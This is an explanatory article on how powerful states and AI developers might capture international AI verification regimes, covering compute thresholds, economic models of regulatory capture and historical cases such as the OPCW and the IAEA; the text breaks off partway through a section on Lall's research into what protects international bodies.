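# Capture of international AI verification regimes by powerful states and firms

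## What AI verification covers and what counts as capture

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face an old arms control problem, which is that a promise to hold back is worth little if nobody can tell whether the other side keeps it. In AI verification, states or bodies acting for them check whether such promises are kept, and they increasingly check the companies that build AI systems as well as governments. No worldwide verification regime operates yet. The United States and China discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, but by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it was still not working and senior officials relied on contacting each other directly. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song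 and colleagues (2026) argue that the two countries could cooperate on more risks if each had better reason to believe the other was keeping its word.

A powerful state or firm can also turn such an arrangement to its own ends, which is called capture. People use both "verification" and "capture" loosely, so the terms need to be defined.

### Checking and disclosing

The vocabulary of verification comes from arms control. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, describes verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply with an agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues apply this idea to AI, with member states assessing each other's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier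 AI*, a brief by independent scientists, brings in companies, because the claims to be verified concern how developers train, test and run their models.

Verification means checking that a party keeps to an agreed rule, using evidence that the party does not fully control. The control condition matters most, because readers cannot verify a firm's published safety results if they have only the firm's word for them. A duty to disclose information, whether or not anyone checks it, is a transparency measure. Lawmakers in several places have chosen this lighter option, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Disclosed information can contribute to verification once someone compares it with another source.

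The verified party is the state or firm under scrutiny, and the verifier is the body that collects the evidence and states a finding. In an agreement between equals, each state is both. The best-known verifier is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities to confirm that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. AI has no comparable verifier. The closest equivalents are the AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, mostly by agreement with the developers.

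### From a registry entry to a penalty

The lightest measure is an entry in a model registry, an official list of AI models with set information about each. A training-run notification reveals more about a firm's plans, because the firm must tell an authority that it is training, or is about to train, a model above a certain size. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which the developer notifies its government or an international body, and the company that rents out the computers confirms the notice before it grants access. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Even a short report can hurt the firm, which may be admitting a fault.

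Above these are methods in which the verifier examines things directly. In an outside audit, independent people examine documents, question staff and test models. In a data-centre inspection, they enter the building or attach devices to the hardware to learn what the machines are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into confirming that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. The second task covers both hidden data centres and unexplained activity in known ones. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they tried today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

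Penalties are not really a form of checking, but they rank at the top because they change how much every measure below them matters to the verified party. Registry entries, notices and incident reports are light measures, which require little of the verified party and the verifier. Inspection or audit with intrusive access, backed by penalties, is demanding enforcement.

Many of these duties begin only above a compute threshold, a limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that computers carry out in training. A rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text that the model processes). Take an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

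6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The same number can also be estimated from the hardware. If 20,000 chips each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 52 days, so a verifier who can count chips and days can roughly check what the developer declares. This run triggers duties under the European Union's AI Act because it is well above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it triggers none under the 10^26 threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, since it reaches only about a third of that amount.

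Thresholds also become outdated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that the computing power used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and a threshold that once covered a handful of models comes to cover many more. But as algorithms improve, a developer can reach a dangerous capability with less computing and stay under the threshold. Baker and colleagues make the related point that proving a run used fewer than a given number of operations does not show that the number was the right threshold.

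### The chain from rule to consequence

Any regime, from a simple register to an inspectorate, involves the same seven steps, and capture can happen at each of them.

1. Setting the rule: governments or a regulator decide what the verified party must do or refrain from.
2. Setting the threshold: they fix the size, level of danger or date at which the rule starts to apply, and the method of counting.
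3. Supplying the data: someone, usually the verified party, hands over the information.
4. Checking it: the verifier compares that information with evidence from elsewhere.
5. Stating a finding: somebody with the authority to do so declares whether the party complied.
6. Contesting it: the verified party or a third party challenges the finding, if the regime gives it that power, which is known as recourse.
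7. Acting on it: governments, regulators or customers impose a consequence, or decline to.

States have fought over whether the international bodies that check compliance should also judge it. Dorn and Scott (2000) describe strong resistance to this, notably from the United States. In the negotiations over chemical weapons, American diplomats insisted that the treaty's own organisation should not vote on whether a country had complied. A panel of government experts took a similar position in *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which says that international bodies may check compliance but member states have the ultimate responsibility for judging it. Governments can therefore leave a case without a verdict even when inspectors have done honest work.

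The same panel held that verification deters violations only when clear and assured consequences follow. A party that can block those consequences has little reason to tamper with the data or pressure the inspectors, so anyone looking for capture may find no sign of it in the early steps of the chain.

### Cheap for whom?

"Low cost" can mean cheap for the verified party, cheap for the verifier, or cheap to create and leave. These often come apart.

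In their handbook, UNIDIR and VERTIC list industry's concerns about inspections as bad publicity, the loss of trade secrets, the direct expense of preparing information and hosting inspectors, and the loss of staff time that could go to more productive work. The verifier's expenses depend on how much it tries to monitor. Continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, they note, while declarations, data analysis and random inspections do an adequate job for much less. Treating countries equally adds to the expense. The IAEA spends enormous resources on countries that will probably never cheat, because it would be hard to get suspected countries to agree to a regime that singled them out.

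A firm might complete a registry entry in an afternoon, but a verifier would need access to the models themselves to confirm every entry. Verification devices built into AI chips would be harder to develop, but if they worked, each further check could cost both sides very little. Optimists told the UN Scientific Advisory Board that such a system would need tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, while pessimists told it that this could not be done at all.

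How easily a state can join or leave a measure is separate from how much the measure demands of it. Two governments can set up a hotline in a week and abandon it by no longer answering. A treaty duty to send the same notices might take years to negotiate, and withdrawing from it might do real diplomatic damage. A member that can leave easily can threaten to leave, so even a measure that demands little of everyone may give a powerful state considerable leverage.

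### A test for capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people allege capture far too often. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they define capture as regulation consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, through that industry's intent and action. To meet their test, an accuser must give an account of the public interest that could be shown to be wrong, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the special interest, and show that the special interest intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

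They wrote about domestic regulators and mostly about industry, but they allow that other interests, such as labour unions, can also capture a regulation. By the same logic, a state could too. Capture of a verification regime therefore means that a powerful party repeatedly turns an arrangement away from its public purpose and towards that party's own interest.

Under this test, a benefit proves little, because a firm may profit from a rule through coincidence or official error, or because the rule serves everybody. Motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss concede that their high bar will miss some real cases, but they accept this because they consider false diagnoses much more common. That seems harder to justify for international verification, where the relevant papers are often confidential and a failure to prove intent may reflect poor access to them more than what the party did.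 Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, use a looser definition for AI, which is easier to satisfy and therefore easier to abuse: an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through identifiable channels.

The public interest is also hard to define. When Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in early 2024, preventing harm came up as a goal of regulation in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the full list ran to 14 goals, some of which conflict. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that a practical solution is to take the intent of the statute as the standard and ask whether special interests have moved policy away from it. For a treaty, the equivalent is the purpose that its members agreed and wrote down. This standard works well for the later steps of the chain but badly for setting the rule and the threshold, because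 a party that captured the drafting will have written its own preferences into the text.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the special interest reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with none, and strong when the public would gain from scrapping or wholly replacing the regime. Capture can also make rules either stricter or weaker. An established firm may want heavy audit duties that smaller rivals cannot afford, or it may want duties that require nothing of substance, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

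A hypothetical case shows the limits of what counts as capture. Suppose a treaty requires developers to notify an international registry of every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and the purpose stated in its preamble is to give early notice of any model on that scale. A developer plans the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run calculated above.

If the developer publishes a paper in favour of a 10^26 threshold and wins over some of the delegations, it is lobbying. The delegates may be right to agree, and influence that leaves the public no worse off is not capture. The developer is protecting legitimate secrets if it covers screens showing a customer's data during an inspection but lets the inspectors count the chips and read the power meters. Arms inspectors call this managed access and have long accepted shrouded equipment and switched-off computers. Such limits are acceptable if the verifier can still reach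 a finding.

Now suppose the drafters forgot to say whether a training run in several stages counts as one run. The developer, for ordinary engineering reasons, trains in four stages of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and owes no notice. The developer benefits and the registry receives no information, but this is a gap in the treaty rather than capture, because nobody distorted the rules or how they were applied.

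The loophole becomes capture when the developer notices it and works to keep it open. Its engineers split the training run into four stages to stay under the threshold, and at its request a friendly government blocks a clarifying note in the treaty's technical committee two years in a row. The regime has now moved away from its stated purpose, and the developer intended that change and helped cause it. The four stages look the same from outside as before, so only the developer's planning documents and the committee's minutes would distinguish the two cases.

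### What changes when firms are checked

When a regime checks firms as well as states, the central question is whether low-cost measures resist capture better than costly enforcement, and there are arguments on both sides. The verified party's stake is what it expects to lose if the verifier makes an honest finding and somebody acts on it. The cost of capture is what must be spent to bend the rule, the evidence or the finding. A firm has little reason to corrupt anybody over a notice that leads to nothing worse than a phone call, and much more reason when an inspection could shut down its data centre. But the firm writes the notice itself, so it can easily falsify it. Low-cost measures therefore reduce both the stake and the cost of capture, and it isn't obvious which falls faster. Formal models of capture depend on that comparison.

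Older arms control is only a partial guide to AI verification. Its hardest cases concerned governments, and strong governments could bargain for lighter treatment, as the nuclear-weapon states did. Unlike a government, an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence, including the training logs, the models and the staff who understand them. Harack and colleagues note that satellites and intelligence work can reveal the broad outlines of another country's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what the chips compute. The verifier has to learn that from the party being verified or from hardware on that party's premises.

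Some firms will cooperate gladly. In their handbook, UNIDIR and VERTIC report that chemical companies could advertise that inspectors had found them compliant. They also warn that a cheating state may seek a "clean bill of health" as cover. A cheating firm could want one for the same reason.

A firm's home state, where it is based, can shield the firm by classifying its records or refusing entry to inspectors, and can expose it by compelling it to hand the records over. Sometimes the state can do neither well. Experts convened by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs found that some states have serious problems controlling private bodies on their territory, and a developer can rent computing power in another jurisdiction. Foreign governments may also want access to a rival's leading laboratory for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint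 could leak sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would make it harder for one government to use inspections against a competitor's firms, but it could also give the home state a veto, depending on how the approvals work.

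## When capturing a verifier pays

Economists often treat capture as a purchase, in which a firm weighs its stake against the cost of capture. Two models of domestic regulation formalize this comparison, and together they provide a rough way to judge which AI verification measures a powerful party would find worth capturing.

### Paying for silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; journal version 1991) describes three parties: a monopoly firm, an agency that supervises it, and a Congress that sets the terms on which the firm operates. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient, but Congress doesn't. The agency finds out with a probability that depends on its budget, and otherwise learns nothing. Its evidence is "hard", meaning that the agency can hide it but can't forge it. An agency that has found proof can hand it over or claim that its search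 failed.

Suppose the agency learns that the firm is efficient. If the agency tells Congress, Congress pays the firm only what an efficient firm needs. If it doesn't, Congress has to leave the firm some extra profit, because an efficient firm would otherwise pose as an inefficient one. The firm would lose that profit if the agency reported what it knew, so it has a reason to pay the agency to stay silent. An inefficient firm earns no extra profit either way, so it has no reason to pay.

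The payment is seldom cash. Laffont and Tirole list later jobs in the industry, personal friendships, restraint in criticising the agency, and campaign money for politicians who have influence over it. Favours like these are inefficient, partly because they carry legal risk and partly because an official would usually prefer the money. A dollar's worth of benefit to the agency therefore costs the firm more than a dollar. Congress can keep the agency honest by paying it a reward for unwelcome evidence that the firm cannot profitably match:

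reward for honesty ≥ stake ÷ cost to the firm of giving the agency one dollar of benefit

If the stake is $10 million and each dollar of benefit costs two dollars, the reward must be at least $5 million. Doubling the stake doubles this minimum.

Since public money is scarce, Congress in the model also cuts the stake by offering inefficient firms a contract closer to reimbursing their costs, which leaves an efficient firm less to gain from posing as inefficient. But a firm on such a contract makes less effort to reduce costs, produces less and charges more. The possibility of bribery therefore leaves the public worse off, even though nobody takes a bribe in this version of the model.

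In AI verification, an inspector's reward would have to grow with the developer's stake, which could be thousands of times the inspector's salary. Smaller changes may still help. A field experiment in India made pollution auditors' reports more accurate by changing how the auditors were chosen and paid. But rewarding adverse findings is safe only when inspectors can't easily exaggerate them, and a judgement that a model's answers are dangerous is much easier to exaggerate than a count of chips.

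The value of silence also depends on what happens when the verifier reports nothing. Laffont and Tirole consider a Congress that can do without inefficient firms and shuts them down. An efficient firm then gains nothing by posing as inefficient, so it doesn't benefit from the agency's silence. A comparable AI rule would bar a developer from releasing a model until it proved that it had complied. A verifier who reported nothing would not help the developer, but one who could be persuaded to certify a false proof would be very useful.

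### Penalties that invite pressure

*The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer 2001, published in a journal in 2003) argues that the United States turned from courts to regulatory agencies between 1887 and 1917 because large firms had learned to subvert the courts. In its model, a firm can make life unpleasant for an enforcer through delay, intimidation, attacks on the enforcer's character, complaints to superiors or donations to political opponents. The enforcer gives up once this outweighs what he or she gains from enforcing the law. If making the enforcer give up costs the firm less than the fine, the firm does that instead of paying the fine.

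Suppose a safety measure costs $2 million and an inspector catches half of the firms that skip it. A fine of $4 million is just enough to make the measure worth buying. If subverting the enforcer costs a firm $10 million, Glaeser and Shleifer would set the fine between $4 million and $10 million. A larger fine would add no deterrence, because any firm that faced it would lose less by subverting the enforcer than by paying.

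If the inspector catches only one violator in ten, the fine has to rise to $20 million. But if a firm that is caught can escape the fine by paying $10 million, it expects to lose only $1 million by skipping the measure. That is less than the measure costs, so no fine will deter it, however large. Glaeser and Shleifer use this reasoning against the economist Gary Becker's proposal that governments save money on detection by punishing violators rarely but heavily.

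Glaeser and Shleifer formally assume that the firm builds its capacity for pressure in advance, yet they compare X with the whole fine, as a firm would once an inspector had caught it. A firm paying in advance would weigh the fine by the chance of facing it, so the fine would have to be larger before building that capacity was worthwhile. But the firm could also use the same lawyers and lobbyists in every later case, which would make the spending more worthwhile.

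The problem is worse with large firms, because harm and the cost of precautions grow with the firm. If X does not grow too, a large firm pays less per unit of output to escape the law. Precedent can also raise the stakes of a small case. Glaeser and Shleifer note that a steel mill that concedes liability for one accident exposes itself to claims over every similar accident. An AI developer would face the same risk if a ruling on how to count a training run done in several stages applied to all its later runs.

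Where X is very low, they recommend no rule. In 1992, Russia's government set up an anti-monopoly commission that could not stand up to the large enterprises. It instead drew up lists of small firms, such as bakeries, that might abuse local market power, and many of these firms had to pay bribes to get off the lists. An international verifier too weak to confront the largest AI developers could similarly spend its time on small ones.

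Their preference for regulators over courts is open to dispute. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that firms can subvert either one, so neither is better in general. For AI, too, replacing large fines with lighter duties helps only if the office administering those duties is reasonably hard to subvert.

### A condition for capture

The two models suggest a simple condition. It is an illustration rather than a result from either of them. Let S be the stake and K the cost of capture, including the expected loss if the attempt comes to light. Capture pays when

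S > K, where S = (probability of action × penalty) + cost of the duties triggered

The last term matters because a finding can be expensive even without a fine. The developer may have to commission an audit, improve its security or delay a release.

Take an invented developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year, which has carried out a training run above a treaty's threshold without declaring it. An honest verifier would find this out. The developer could face three different regimes:

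- Under the bare notice, the fine for failing to file is $2 million, there is a 5% chance that anybody imposes it, and nothing else follows.
- A second regime uses the same notice and the same small office, but a run above the threshold also triggers tests and an outside audit, which cost the developer $60 million with the delay they cause.
- The third regime has inspectors and a fine of 3% of turnover, or $600 million, with a 30% chance of action. The same $60 million of duties apply.

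| Measure | Probability × penalty | Duties triggered | Stake S | Cost of capture K | S > K? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | $0.1 million | none | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Notice that triggers duties | $0.1 million | $60 million | $60.1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Inspection with turnover-based fine | $180 million | $60 million | $240 million | $150 million | Yes |

The values of K are guesses. Half a million dollars might pay for lawyers and consultants to persuade a small office to accept a misleading figure. Inspectors from several countries who keep separate copies of the evidence would be much harder to influence, and exposure would cost the developer far more.

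On these numbers, the notice that triggers duties is by far the most exposed to capture, since its stake is about 120 times the cost of capture. For the inspection, the ratio is 1.6. Before breaking the inspection rule, the developer could have complied for $60 million, less than the $150 million it costs to capture the inspectors. Capturing them therefore appeals mainly to a developer that already has a violation to hide. With the notice, capture is cheaper than complying from the start.

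The inspectors would also be safe from capture if the chance of action on their findings fell below 15%, because the stake would then drop under $150 million. This would not be good for the regime, since capture would be unprofitable only because findings rarely led to action.

S and K are not independent. In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998), the cost of collusion depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how strongly the supervisor dislikes risk. A case worth $240 million would probably also attract journalists and rival governments, which would raise K. The table leaves out this effect.

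### Are light measures safer?

The argument that light measures reduce the stake, S, holds for a notice that triggers nothing expensive. Once a notice triggers expensive duties, S comes from those duties, however light the paperwork, while K still reflects one small office that depends on data from the firm.

Such an office may not be worth capturing. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm pays the agency to hide something the agency has discovered. An office with no independent source of information discovers very little, so the firm has little reason to pay it and can just leave the training run unreported. If the office notices false or missing notices 2% of the time and the penalty is $10 million, the expected cost of withholding is $0.2 million. That is less than the $0.5 million that capture costs and far less than the $60 million of duties. The registry would then be wrong even though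 an investigator would find no improper influence over the office.

Light measures therefore need some evidence that the firm doesn't control. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer give the verifier a record of its training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. The verifier then tests whether the record is genuine. A model fits text it has just trained on unusually well, so one test checks whether each saved copy best fits the data used immediately before it was saved. The added computing can be as little as 1.3% of the original run. Repeating the runs in full is impractical, because a government would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined.

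These checks would make a false record riskier, and Choi and colleagues assume that a developer lies only if it expects to get away with it. But they tested their methods on small language models, have not proved that the methods resist every attack, and expect to miss changes that affect only a few data points. The verifier also needs access to the training data and the model, which is much more than an ordinary notice contains.

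Better evidence doesn't help when the threshold itself has been captured. Suppose the registry is now well guarded, so that distorting a single report costs $80 million. Each run has only $60 million of duties at stake, so capturing a report doesn't pay. But if the developer plans 20 such runs over five years, raising the threshold above all of them saves it $1.2 billion, which would easily justify spending $100 million to capture the threshold. (Honest persuasion would still count only as lobbying.) Every report would then be accurate, so checking reports wouldn't uncover the problem.

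Light measures resist capture mainly when little depends on them. They can resist it better when they draw on independent evidence and when the developer cannot easily change the threshold, but both require money and political effort.

### When the home state has a stake

The home state can change both sides of the condition. Suppose an honest finding would cost the developer $60 million and its government $100 million, because the finding would also reveal how much computing power the country has for military work. If K is $120 million, neither would capture the verifier alone. Together they would lose $160 million from an honest finding, so capture pays. The government can probably lower K as well, since it controls the inspectors' visas and the classification of documents.

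Laffont and Tirole describe a related effect when they add residents who suffer from the firm's pollution and want it to produce less. The firm wants to hide evidence that it is efficient. The residents want to hide evidence that it is inefficient, because output is lower if Congress doesn't learn this. Laffont and Tirole call the two groups "objective accomplices", and their pressures add up instead of cancelling out. But the two never pay to hide the same evidence, so the model doesn't cover a developer and a government that pool their money to hide one fact. Such a pair is probably more dangerous, provided they can agree on who pays.

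The interests of a government and a developer can also diverge. The government may worry about an accident on its own territory, or want more control over a firm that has become too independent. Each can expose the other. The government has customs records of chip imports and can ask the electricity company how much power a data centre uses, while the developer may know that officials have ordered an undeclared training run for the army.

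Suppose the developer's stake is still $60 million and K is only $40 million, so capture would normally pay. If the government is prepared to spend $30 million to get the truth reported, the developer has to match that too, which raises the cost of capture to $70 million, more than its stake. In another version of Laffont and Tirole's model, customers who gain from a truthful report similarly bid against customers who want a false one. A companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making: Regulatory Institutions* (1988), considers regulatory hearings, at which advocacy groups can challenge a regulator that has sided with industry.

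Rivalry like this helps only if someone outside it can receive and test the evidence. A government could make false accusations against a firm it wanted to control, and a developer's employees might face prison for revealing a military project. The threat of exposure can also lead both sides to agree privately to keep quiet.

### High compliance with easy rules

If capture is hard to observe, using compliance as a substitute measure can mislead. A registry can seem to be working because every developer reports to it on time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate the problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* with a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may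 have chosen easier music.

Governments choose their treaties too, and they may prefer ones they can easily keep. Downs and colleagues define the depth of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries each start with a tariff of 100%. Cheating becomes more tempting as the agreed cut gets larger, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. A 5% cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even if the punishment lasts forever, the countries can sustain a cut of at most about 37%.

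They find the same pattern in real treaties. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also strengthened enforcement by ending each country's power to block rulings against it.

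The evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required large cuts but had no enforcement provisions, although they wonder how deep these treaties were, since the Soviet system was collapsing. They also call their measure of depth crude, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty.

The managerial school takes the opposing view. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states generally intend to keep their agreements. Governments cannot recalculate their interests every day, so officials follow the established rule, and anyone who proposes to break it has a lot of persuading to do. Many violations are not deliberate cheating. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and governments rarely use them. Chayes and Chayes consider compliance sufficient if its overall level is acceptable to the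 parties.

Chayes and Chayes also respond to the charge that states sign only easy treaties. They agree that states choose agreements that suit their interests, but argue that negotiation can change what states take those interests to be. A treaty that seems to demand little when it is signed may already have changed behaviour during the talks. This is reasonable, and might explain some of the early cuts under the Montreal Protocol. But Chayes and Chayes accept that compliance is different from effectiveness. They note that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

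The argument that states comply with treaties out of habit and because they consented to them applies less well to AI firms. Large developers have compliance departments and routines, so the point about habit still applies. The point about consent doesn't, since a government can sign a treaty that its firms dislike. If those firms then comply with a demanding rule, their compliance is stronger evidence that the rule changes behavior than a state's compliance with a treaty it chose. If the firms helped to write the rule, however, they may comply only because it asks little of them. A register that requires only documents developers already publish could have perfect compliance without changing what developers do, and nobody would have a reason to capture it.

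### Large fines and willingness to join

Deeper rules need stronger enforcement, which may keep countries and firms out of the regime. The invented developer again has duties of $60 million for each large run, but now every adverse finding brings a fine. Inspectors catch 40% of hidden runs and wrongly fine 2% of honest developers. On average, compliance costs $60 million plus 2% of the fine. Hiding the run costs 40% of the fine plus 40% of the duties, because the developer must still carry out the duties if caught. Compliance is cheaper once the fine exceeds about $95 million.

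If capturing the inspectors costs $150 million, a developer they catch never loses more than that, so hiding the run costs it at most 40% of $150 million, or $60 million. Complying costs at least as much, so no fine will deter it. If capture costs $300 million, a fine of $95 million is enough to deter the developer. Raising the fine above $240 million doesn't deter it any further and gives it a reason to capture the inspectors. The European Union sets fines as a share of turnover, which for such a developer could easily exceed $240 million.

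Joining also has to be worthwhile for the developer. Suppose membership is worth $100 million to it for each run, perhaps because members can buy chips and sell in each other's markets. It would stay in even if the fine were more than a billion dollars, since honest developers rarely pay it. If membership is worth only $61 million, the developer would leave if the fine were above $50 million, and a $50 million fine is too small to deter cheating. Governments rather than firms decide whether to join a treaty, but a developer can ask its government to stay out or move its training runs to a country outside the treaty.

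Better detection eases all of these problems. If inspectors caught 80% of hidden runs and made no more mistakes than before, a fine of about $16 million would be enough. Even the developer with little to gain from membership would stay, and capturing the verifier would no longer be worth $150 million. But inspectors would probably need much more access to the developer's computers and staff to reach 80%, and a government that can tolerate a large fine may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its leading laboratory.

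## How powerful states steer international verification bodies

Governments set up international verifiers, pay for them and choose who runs them. A powerful government that expects an unwelcome finding can therefore use its ordinary rights as a member to steer the verifier, without having to bribe an inspector or falsify a record. This often makes capture easier for a state than for a firm, and harder to distinguish from normal diplomacy.

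### Votes and money

Voting rules determine who can block a finding. Every government has a veto if members decide by consensus, but none does if they decide by simple majority with one vote each. The political scientist Ranjit Lall notes in *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) that weighted votes combined with a high threshold often give a veto only to the largest members. The United States has enough votes to block major decisions at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

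At the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The agency's statute sets aside seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so a few governments sit almost permanently while most members take turns. If the board finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty to protect an ally.

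A charter may also be a poor guide to how members decide. Almost half of the 54 institutions that Lall examined have at least one governing body that is supposed to vote by majority but works by consensus in practice. Small states may therefore be less able to outvote a powerful one than the rules suggest.

Large contributors can also influence a verification body through its funding. They can cut or delay their payments, or earmark them, which means restricting what the recipient may spend them on. For example, a hypothetical AI verifier has a budget of $100 million a year. One government provides $40 million but reserves $30 million of it for checking data centres in a rival country. That leaves $70 million for checking everyone else, including the donor. Even if the inspectors work honestly and every finding is accurate, the donor has changed who gets checked, and an outside review of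 the findings would not reveal this.

Contributors have also used money to stop an organisation from growing. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017), an article on 53 organisations, describes how developing countries gained influence at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in the 1960s and 1970s and demanded more field programmes and food aid. Developed countries did not want to meet these demands, and from 1980 they reduced, delayed and withheld contributions and occasionally threatened to leave.

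### Removing the head

Governments can also replace the person in charge. In 1997 the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani became the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning those weapons. Members re-elected him unanimously in 2000. Two years later the United States accused him of mismanagement and pressed him to resign. He refused, and an American motion of no confidence failed in the executive council. The United States then called for a special conference of all members, which dismissed him in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the delegations that took part.

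Bustani has said the real reason for his removal was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW inspectors would then have gone to Iraq, which would have complicated the American case for war. American officials maintained that the problem was how he ran the organisation.

Bustani took his case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful because international officials cannot be independent if member states can remove them at will. It awarded Bustani damages, but he did not return to office, and his successor had already run the organisation for a year.

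Capture requires repeated bending of the rules, so a single dismissal with a disputed motive does not qualify. The dismissal probably had its main effect on later heads of such bodies, who now know that the legal remedy comes after they have lost the job. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the government that led the campaign paid only its share.

### Supplying intelligence and staff

Inspectors often need satellite images, intercepted messages and technical specialists, and only a few governments have these to spare. UNSCOM, the UN commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament in the 1990s, relied heavily on experts on loan from governments. In 1999 American officials told reporters that American spies had worked under cover on its inspection teams. Iraq had been making the same accusation for years, and the officials' statements damaged the commission's claim to neutrality. The Security Council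 required the staff of UNSCOM's successor to be UN employees.

Accurate intelligence can also distort a regime. If a government passes on everything it knows about its rivals and nothing about its friends, inspectors will find many more violations among the rivals. They cannot easily correct for this because they don't know what the government has withheld.

Verification bodies can challenge false intelligence if they have the expertise to test it. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that US-supplied documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. The finding did not prevent the war, but it shows that a verifier can contradict its most powerful member when it has its own analysts. An AI verifier that borrowed all its model testers from American or Chinese institutions would find this much harder.

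### Exempting one's own sites

The most valuable privilege is exemption from inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. In return, they promised to pursue disarmament in good faith.

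Each of the five nuclear-weapon states later made a "voluntary offer", a list of civilian facilities that the IAEA may inspect. Each government chooses the facilities on its list and can remove one for national security reasons. The IAEA has limited money and inspects only some of the listed facilities. The offers were partly meant to reassure West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries, which worried that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American and British competitors.

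The treaty's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states has a reasonable defence. The treaty is meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and inspecting a power station in a country that already has thousands of warheads does little for that purpose. The five would probably not have joined on equal terms. The exemption also isn't capture if capture means departing from the purpose members agreed to, because it is written into the treaty. The better objection is that the strongest parties shaped that purpose.

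India rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 2008, at American urging, the main supplier countries agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, which still had not joined the treaty. Other governments could conclude that refusing an unequal treaty sometimes benefits a country.

The defence is weaker for AI. An exemption for the leading powers would leave out the United States and China, where most developers of the most advanced models are based. A verifier would then spend its time on countries that train few such models. A narrower exemption for military computing could cause the same problem if each government alone decided what counted as military. A 1998 US law sets a precedent for this kind of discretion by letting the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that may threaten national security.

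A powerful state that cannot get an exemption can threaten to leave the regime. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that American withdrawals from climate agreements, human rights bodies and the World Health Organization have weakened international institutions. These withdrawals also make future threats to leave more believable. If the United States left an AI verification regime, inspectors would lose access to most of the leading developers. They would lose very little if a country without such developers left, so only a few members can use this threat effectively.

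### What protects an international body

Lall examined whether state interference makes international bodies perform worse. His 2023 dataset covers 54 institutions, most of them global. Their performance ratings come from six sets of evaluations, five by individual donor governments and one by a joint assessment network. He combined the ratings in each set into a single score.

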